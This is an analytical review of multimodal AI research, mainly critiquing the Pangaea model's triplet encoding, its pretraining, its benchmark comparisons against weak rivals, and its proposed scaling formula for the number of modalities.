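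Longer reasoning helped little with pictures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each. With less reasoning, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Longer reasoning can't do much for a model that has misread the picture. A second benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), attributes 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception and only 5% to reasoning. Most of the other failures involved things a picture implies but doesn't show, such as objects hidden behind an obstacle.

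Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the image encodings. The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues built the exam. They kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed, and 58% of the final questions include a picture. A perception error can also arise after the input layer, for instance because the model saw too few examples of counting in training.

The pattern of failures is ambiguous too. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four variants of a task, it usually failed only one. An encoding that always lost the information needed for counting should cause trouble on all four. But different models often failed the same variant, and in one group of spatial questions 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The pictures in those variants may contain details that the usual encodings blur, or they may be harder for another reason, such as overlapping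 objects.

Gemma 4 12B's score on infographics rose from 58.7% to 88.4% at a higher resolution that used four times as many image tokens. This comparison comes close to changing only the encoding. Running the exam's pictures through one model at several resolutions would show how many mistakes on the exam also come from too few image tokens.

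## Every kind of data as triplets: the Pangaea model

Meta-Transformer, Omni-C and Omni-Encoder all keep a separate input layer for each modality. Pangaea, which researchers at Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University presented in September 2025, is an attempt to do without these layers. Chang and colleagues built it to unite the "Intelligence Islands" that they attribute to separate encodings. If they are right about the cause, a single encoding should let one model learn from all data and carry what it learns from one modality to another.

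Their encoding starts from the idea that any sample consists of values and relations between values. That makes it a weighted graph, with the values as nodes and the relations as edges. A list of the edges contains the whole graph, so a set of triplets can stand for it:

(u, e, v)

where u and v are two values and e is the relation between them. A temperature record might contain the triplet (12 degrees, one hour apart, 13 degrees). Chang and colleagues argue that triplets reduce every topology to the same form. A network can then gather the statistical regularities of all modalities, which they call "universal knowledge".

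Listing every pair of single values is impractical. A series of 256 readings has 32,640 pairs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion. Pangaea therefore pairs blocks of values and uses only a few of the possible pairs.

### Building the triplets

Each triplet becomes one token of 512 numbers.

1. Take two blocks of values, a and b, and fill each up with zeros to a length of 384.
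2. Join them into one vector of 768 numbers and multiply it by a matrix W, which is the same for all modalities.
3. Number the original places that the values came from, look up an embedding for each number, and average these embeddings. This is the relation.
4. Add an embedding for j, the position of the triplet in the sequence.

As a formula,

token = W · [pad(a), pad(b)] + (1/n) Σ E[i] + P[j]

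where i runs over the n place numbers, E is a table of 1,000 embeddings and P[j] is the position embedding.

A series of 256 readings yields eight triplets. The first pairs readings 1 to 16 with readings 17 to 32, and each half has 16 values followed by 368 zeros. The triplet's relation is the average of the embeddings numbered 1 to 32. The second triplet covers readings 33 to 64, and so on.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 triplets. Each triplet holds two side-by-side blocks of the image, each 16 pixels high and 8 wide. With three colours, each block has exactly 384 values, so it needs no zero padding.

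A table row with d columns yields d triplets, and in each triplet a and b each hold d/2 randomly drawn columns. If coding and rescaling turn the earlier row's age, city, income and car into 0.2, −0.7, 0.4 and 1.0, the first of its four triplets might pair age and income with city and car. Then a is (0.2, 0.4) and b is (−0.7, 1.0), each followed by 382 zeros, and the relation is the average of embeddings 1, 3, 2 and 4.

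In the table encoding, if the two halves never overlap, every triplet contains all four columns, so the average of the four embeddings is always the same. Even if they do overlap, the average doesn't identify which number belongs to which value. The model could still learn that the first slot holds an age, but only if the random draw is the same for every row of the table. Chang and colleagues do not state whether it is. Pangaea's results on tables suggest that the model can somehow tell the columns apart.

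### How much of the encoding is shared

For images and time series, the triplets are ordinary patches. For an image, Pangaea in effect cuts each of a vision transformer's 196 patches down the middle, rejoins the halves and multiplies the result by one matrix. A time-series triplet amounts to a patch of 32 successive readings, the same length that Chronicle uses.

The relation, which was meant to be the new element, contains no information about the individual sample and is in effect a second position embedding. The first triplet of a series always covers readings 1 to 32, so its relation is the same for every series. The same holds for images, sound and text.

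For graphs, this loses information. Each triplet pairs a chosen node with one of 32 sampled neighbours, and its place numbers refer to the node's features, so they are the same for every neighbour. In acetic acid, the triplets for the single-bonded and double-bonded oxygens get the same relation, so the model can distinguish the oxygens only by their own features. The strings of Guo and colleagues record the bond. Pangaea also gives the neighbours position numbers, which brings back the arbitrary order that a set of triplets was meant to avoid.

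Text and point clouds need their own input layers. A point cloud is a set of points in space, for example from a laser scanner, that outlines an object. The table lists the steps that come before the shared matrix.

| Modality | Each half of a triplet | Preparation | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 16 readings | Rescaling | 8 |
| Image | 16 × 8 pixels | Rescaling | 196 |
| Sound | 16 × 8 block of a spectrogram | Conversion to a spectrogram, copied into three colour channels | 256 |
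| Text | One word piece | BERT's tokeniser, then a lookup table with 256 numbers per entry | 256 |
| Table row | Half of the columns | Filling gaps, rescaling each column | One per column |
| Graph node | Features of the node or of a neighbour | Sampling 32 neighbours | 32 |
| Point cloud | A group of neighbouring points | Grouping, then a small network | Half the number of groups |

The small network in the last row comes from *PointGPT* (2023), a model for point clouds. It turns the coordinates of each group of points, measured from the group's centre, into one vector. Two of the seven modalities still have trainable layers of their own, and sound is input as an image, although Chang and colleagues say that their shared tokeniser removes the need to adapt to each modality.

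In Pangaea, five modalities share all their input weights, which is more sharing than Omni-Encoder or Meta-Transformer achieves, but the weights multiply unrelated quantities. The first column of W multiplies the first reading of a window in a series, the first colour value of a block in an image, and whichever column is drawn first in a table. Cutting a table into patches caused the same problem between columns. Pangaea's network has to infer from the zeros and the embeddings what kind of number it has received.

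Triplets have an advantage over text because they keep numbers as numbers. As evidence, Chang and colleagues report that Pangaea did 26.2% better than Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, on two tests of molecules. The two models differ in much more than their encoding, so this result is weak evidence about the benefit of numerical precision. The usual patch matrix and TabPFN's input layer also work on raw values, so this advantage does not require triplets.

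### Training on 296 datasets

Pangaea has about 20 million parameters in eight transformer layers. Its pretraining data came from 296 datasets: 243 tables, 48 collections of time series, three graphs, ImageNet and the English Wikipedia. A sample is a table row, a picture, a graph node, 256 time-series readings or 512 word pieces. Tables account for 16 million of the 28 million samples. Training ran for 240,000 steps of 4,096 samples, or about 35 passes over the data, and took 55 hours on 64 Huawei processors.

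In pretraining, the model restores damaged data, but the damage and the objective depend on the modality. For tables, series and graphs, a tenth of the values are set to zero and the rest receive random noise. The model then reconstructs the whole sample from one extra token at the start of the sequence, with squared error as the loss. For images, it fills in 75% of the triplets. For text, it predicts the 15% of word pieces that are hidden, with the usual loss for predicting tokens. Pretraining requires no labels and no matched data across modalities.

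Each update uses the average of the corrections from all modalities, much as in Omni-Encoder. When Chang and colleagues instead updated the weights separately for each modality, the pretraining loss fell more slowly. They also tried a model with 100 million parameters, which ended with nearly the same loss as the smaller one. They take this as a sign that 28 million samples are too few for the larger model.

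### Gains on 45 tasks

After pretraining, Chang and colleagues replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on each of 45 tasks. They report an average gain of 7.5% over a rival model for each modality, and of 5.4% over the same network trained from random weights, a control that many of the earlier studies lacked. The next table breaks both gains down by task type, using figures calculated from the published scores.

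| Type of task | Tasks | Gain over no pretraining | Gain over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table classification | 11 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Table regression | 13 | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Forecasting | 6 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Images | 3 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Sound | 2 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Graphs | 3 | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| Point clouds | 3 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Text | 4 | 5.1% | 1.2% |

The averages combine gains measured on two scales. For regression and forecasting, a gain is the percentage reduction in squared error, which can look large when the error is already tiny. On the Pol table, the error fell from the rival's 0.009 to 0.003, which counts as a 67% gain. For classification, the gain is in accuracy. On MiniBooNE, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0%, which counts as a 0.6% gain, although it removes 8% of the mistakes.

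The pretrained model's median gain over its rivals is only about 1.7%. Six tasks, five table regressions and one graph, supply about 70% of the total gain. The network had already beaten the rival on all six without pretraining, so those large gains can't be evidence of universal knowledge, contrary to what Chang and colleagues suggest. Over all 45 tasks, the version without pretraining beat the rival on 19, tied on 2 and lost on 24. The pretrained version beat the rival on 44 and tied on the Diamonds table.

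Pretraining made the clearest difference on images, sound, text and point clouds, where the network scored below the rival on all 12 tasks without it and above the rival on all 12 with it. The results on sound and point clouds are the most interesting because neither was in the pretraining data. Chang and colleagues give the average gain on these two as 6.5%, though the scores they list work out at 8.1%. Most of the gain comes from sound, where accuracy on ESC-50, a set of everyday noises, rose from 63.8% to 74.8%. Pangaea takes in a spectrogram as a picture cut into the same patches as a photograph, so this gain may be transfer from ImageNet, which would not require a universal encoding. The point clouds are better evidence for a universal encoding because they resemble nothing in the pretraining data, and they gained between 3% and 6%.

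Another doubt is that some of the gain on tables may come from test rows the model saw in pretraining. Sixteen of the 24 table tasks use datasets whose names also appear in the pretraining list, including Diamonds, Elevators and MiniBooNE, and Chang and colleagues do not explain whether they kept the test rows out of pretraining. The effect is probably modest, because pretraining also helped on the other eight tables. It reduced the error by an average of 9.5% on the four regression tables whose names are not in the pretraining list and by 14.0% on the nine whose names are.

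The results show that pretraining on everything beats no pretraining, but they give less evidence about whether one modality helps another. Chang and colleagues report that pretraining on all five modalities gave results 2.3% better than pretraining on text alone. The informative control, however, is a model pretrained only on the task's own modality, such as tables for a table task or images for an image task. They trained such models for the scaling study described below, but don't report an average for this comparison.

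### The choice of rivals

Chang and colleagues compared Pangaea with XGBoost at its default settings on the 24 tables. *A Comparative Analysis of XGBoost* (2019) compared default and tuned versions of several tree methods on 28 datasets. Tuned XGBoost had the highest accuracy on eight datasets and default XGBoost on three, although the default settings beat the tuned ones on a few. *TabR* (2023), which uses the same collection of tables as Pangaea, compares default models with each other and tuned models with each other. Chang and colleagues cite TabPFN but don't test against it. This omission is partly excusable because the version available then was built for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and their tables average about 20,000.

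For graphs, the baseline was FAGCN, a network designed for graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ. Its scores come from *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023), which found that such specialised networks usually perform worse than standard ones. In the Roman-Empire dataset, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article and the task is to name each word's grammatical role. FAGCN reached 65.2% there, slightly below the 65.9% of a network that ignored the links. GAT-sep, a standard attention network with a small modification, reached 88.8%.

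The baselines for sound and point clouds were also weak. For sound, Chang and colleagues compared Pangaea with a small version of the audio transformer from *AST* (2021). The original scored much higher on the same datasets, without pretraining on a large sound dataset. For point clouds, they chose PointNet++, from 2017, and left out *PointGPT*, whose input network they had borrowed. The table compares Pangaea's results, in per cent, with those of its baselines and these older models. The first three point-cloud tests use scans of real objects, with or without background, and the third also distorts them.

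| Test | Pangaea | Rival in the Pangaea paper | Older specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 74.8 | 66.4 | AST: 88.7 |
| Spoken commands | 97.0 | 95.4 | AST: 98.1 |
| Objects with background | 85.5 | 82.3 | PointGPT-S: 91.6 |
| Objects only | 85.7 | 84.3 | PointGPT-S: 90.0 |
| Distorted objects | 78.7 | 77.9 | PointGPT-S: 86.9 |
| Roman-Empire | 88.1 | 65.2 | GAT-sep: 88.8 |
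| Minesweeper | 88.9 | 88.2 | GAT-sep: 93.9 |
| Tolokers (online workers) | 78.7 | 77.8 | GAT-sep: 83.8 |

The older model is ahead in every row. The test procedures may differ in detail, but most of the gaps are too wide for that to explain them. Size doesn't explain the point-cloud gap either. *PointLoRA* (2025) lists two models with 15 and 22 million parameters that reach 91.2% and 90.0% on objects with background. *Masked Clustering Prediction for Unsupervised Point Cloud Pre-training* (2025) has since raised the three scores to 93.6%, 92.0% and 89.3%. These models were pretrained on 3D shapes, while Pangaea was not. The results show how far a general model still trails a specialised one, but they don't diminish Pangaea's gain over its own untrained version.

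In forecasting, Pangaea was compared with iTransformer, a model trained separately on each dataset. Comparison with VisionTS, which was trained only on photographs, is a harder test. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh1, VisionTS had a lower squared error than Pangaea (0.353 against 0.382), but it used 30 times as much history. On ETTm2, Pangaea's error was lower (0.178 against 0.228).

For text, Chang and colleagues compared Pangaea with BERT-Tiny, one of the smallest versions of BERT. They also tested Pangaea on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects with four options per question. Pangaea scored 27.8% and BERT-Tiny 26.2%, where guessing gives 25%. With about 7,125 questions, Pangaea's score is too high for luck, but it is only about 200 more right answers than guessing would give. Chang and colleagues describe the result as comparable with those of much larger models, RoBERTa (27.9%) and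 ALBERT (27.1%). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports the same scores for RoBERTa and ALBERT. These scores show only that the larger models had hardly learned the task either. In the same study, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

Pangaea beat the listed rivals on 15 scientific tasks, including MMLU. It improved most on predicting the band gap of materials, an electrical property, with an error of 162 against the rival's 253, and on predicting how well ring-shaped peptides cross a membrane, with an error of 0.222 against 0.355. In both cases, the rival's error comes from its own publication, while Chang and colleagues made a new split of the data into training and test sets, so the two models may have been tested on different samples. They ran other rivals, such as XGBoost on measurements from oil wells, at default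 settings.

### The scaling effect of modality

Chang and colleagues also make a claim that goes beyond Pangaea itself, which they call the scaling effect of modality. They pretrained the model on each of the 31 possible combinations of the five modalities and found that performance rises with the number of modalities, x, according to a simple formula.

The derivation treats learning as a series of coin tosses. Each modality either teaches the model universal knowledge, with probability p, or fails to. The tosses are independent, so the probability that all x modalities fail is (1 − p)^x, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^x. The same expression gives the probability that the first success in a series of tosses comes by toss x, known as the cumulative distribution function of a geometric distribution. Chang and colleagues add a constant for what the model learns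 in fine-tuning. Their fit is

y = 1 − (1 − 0.18)^x + 0.14

where y is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Without pretraining, y = 1 − 1 + 0.14 = 0.14. One modality gives 1 − 0.82 + 0.14 = 0.32, and five give 1 − 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.77. The first modality adds 0.18 and the fifth only 0.08.

Strictly, the derivation gives the probability of learning anything at all, not an amount of knowledge. The formula makes more sense if universal knowledge consists of many separate pieces and each modality has an 18% chance of teaching any given piece. The first modality then teaches 18% of the pieces, the second 18% of the remaining 82%, and so on.

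Chang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that, for each type of task, the worst tested version of the model gets 0 and the best gets 1, however small the difference between them. They then averaged over the task types and over all versions with the same number of modalities, which leaves six points. The points at x = 0 and x = 5 each rest on a single version. A formula with two adjustable constants can easily pass close to six points that rise and level off.

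The formula passes 1 at the tenth modality and approaches 1.14 as x grows, though no score can exceed 1. A score of 1 only marks the best version tested so far, and a better version would stretch the scale. The constants 0.18 and 0.14 would then change too, so they are properties of this set of experiments and not of modalities in general.

Given the rescaling, the constant 0.14 may also reflect negative transfer, where pretraining makes performance worse. The version without pretraining would score exactly 0 if it were the worst on every type of task. If its measured score is near the fitted 0.14, some pretrained versions must have done worse than it on some tasks. Similarly, the score of about 0.77 for all five modalities means that some smaller combination did better on at least one type of task.

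Chang and colleagues report that different combinations of the same number of modalities gave different gains, which they call the "affinity phenomenon". They suspect the cause is conflicting signals, like those that arise when one model trains on several tasks. The differing gains contradict the derivation, which assumes that every modality has the same p and that the tosses are independent, so that only the number of modalities matters.

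The averaged curve can hide such differences. Suppose two modalities each taught 30% of the pieces and the other three taught 10% each, which still averages 18%. All five together would teach 1 − 0.7² × 0.9³ = 64% of the pieces, against 63% under the formula. The curve would look almost the same, although adding a strong modality would help three times as much as adding a weak one.

The hardest problem for the claim is that each modality also brings its own data. Adding tables to text more than triples the number of samples. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues found that pretraining on a larger share of the same data improved the results, so the rise with x may partly reflect the amount of data. They describe no runs that increased the number of modalities while keeping the total amount of data fixed, which would separate the two explanations.

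The same kind of curve fitted the results on sound and point clouds. Chang and colleagues see a link with the platonic representation hypothesis, but they acknowledge that the formula lacks a rigorous proof and that the cause of the affinities is unknown.

### Replications and later versions

No replication, published reply or later version of Pangaea seems to have appeared. In December 2025, Pangaea's project page linked only to the paper, whose code section lists the software libraries used but no code or weights for the model.

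Without the code, other researchers would have to guess several details. The token formula produces vectors of 512 numbers, but the transformer layers are described as 256 wide. The formula adds a position embedding to each token, while another passage describes rotary embeddings, the method that Omni-Encoder uses. Researchers would also have to guess how table columns are randomly drawn and how the test rows are handled.

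Computing power should not be a great obstacle to a replication, since the original pretraining took about 3,500 processor-hours. A replication could also train the same network on the same 296 datasets with an ordinary linear input layer for each modality, which is the experiment most needed to support the case for triplets.
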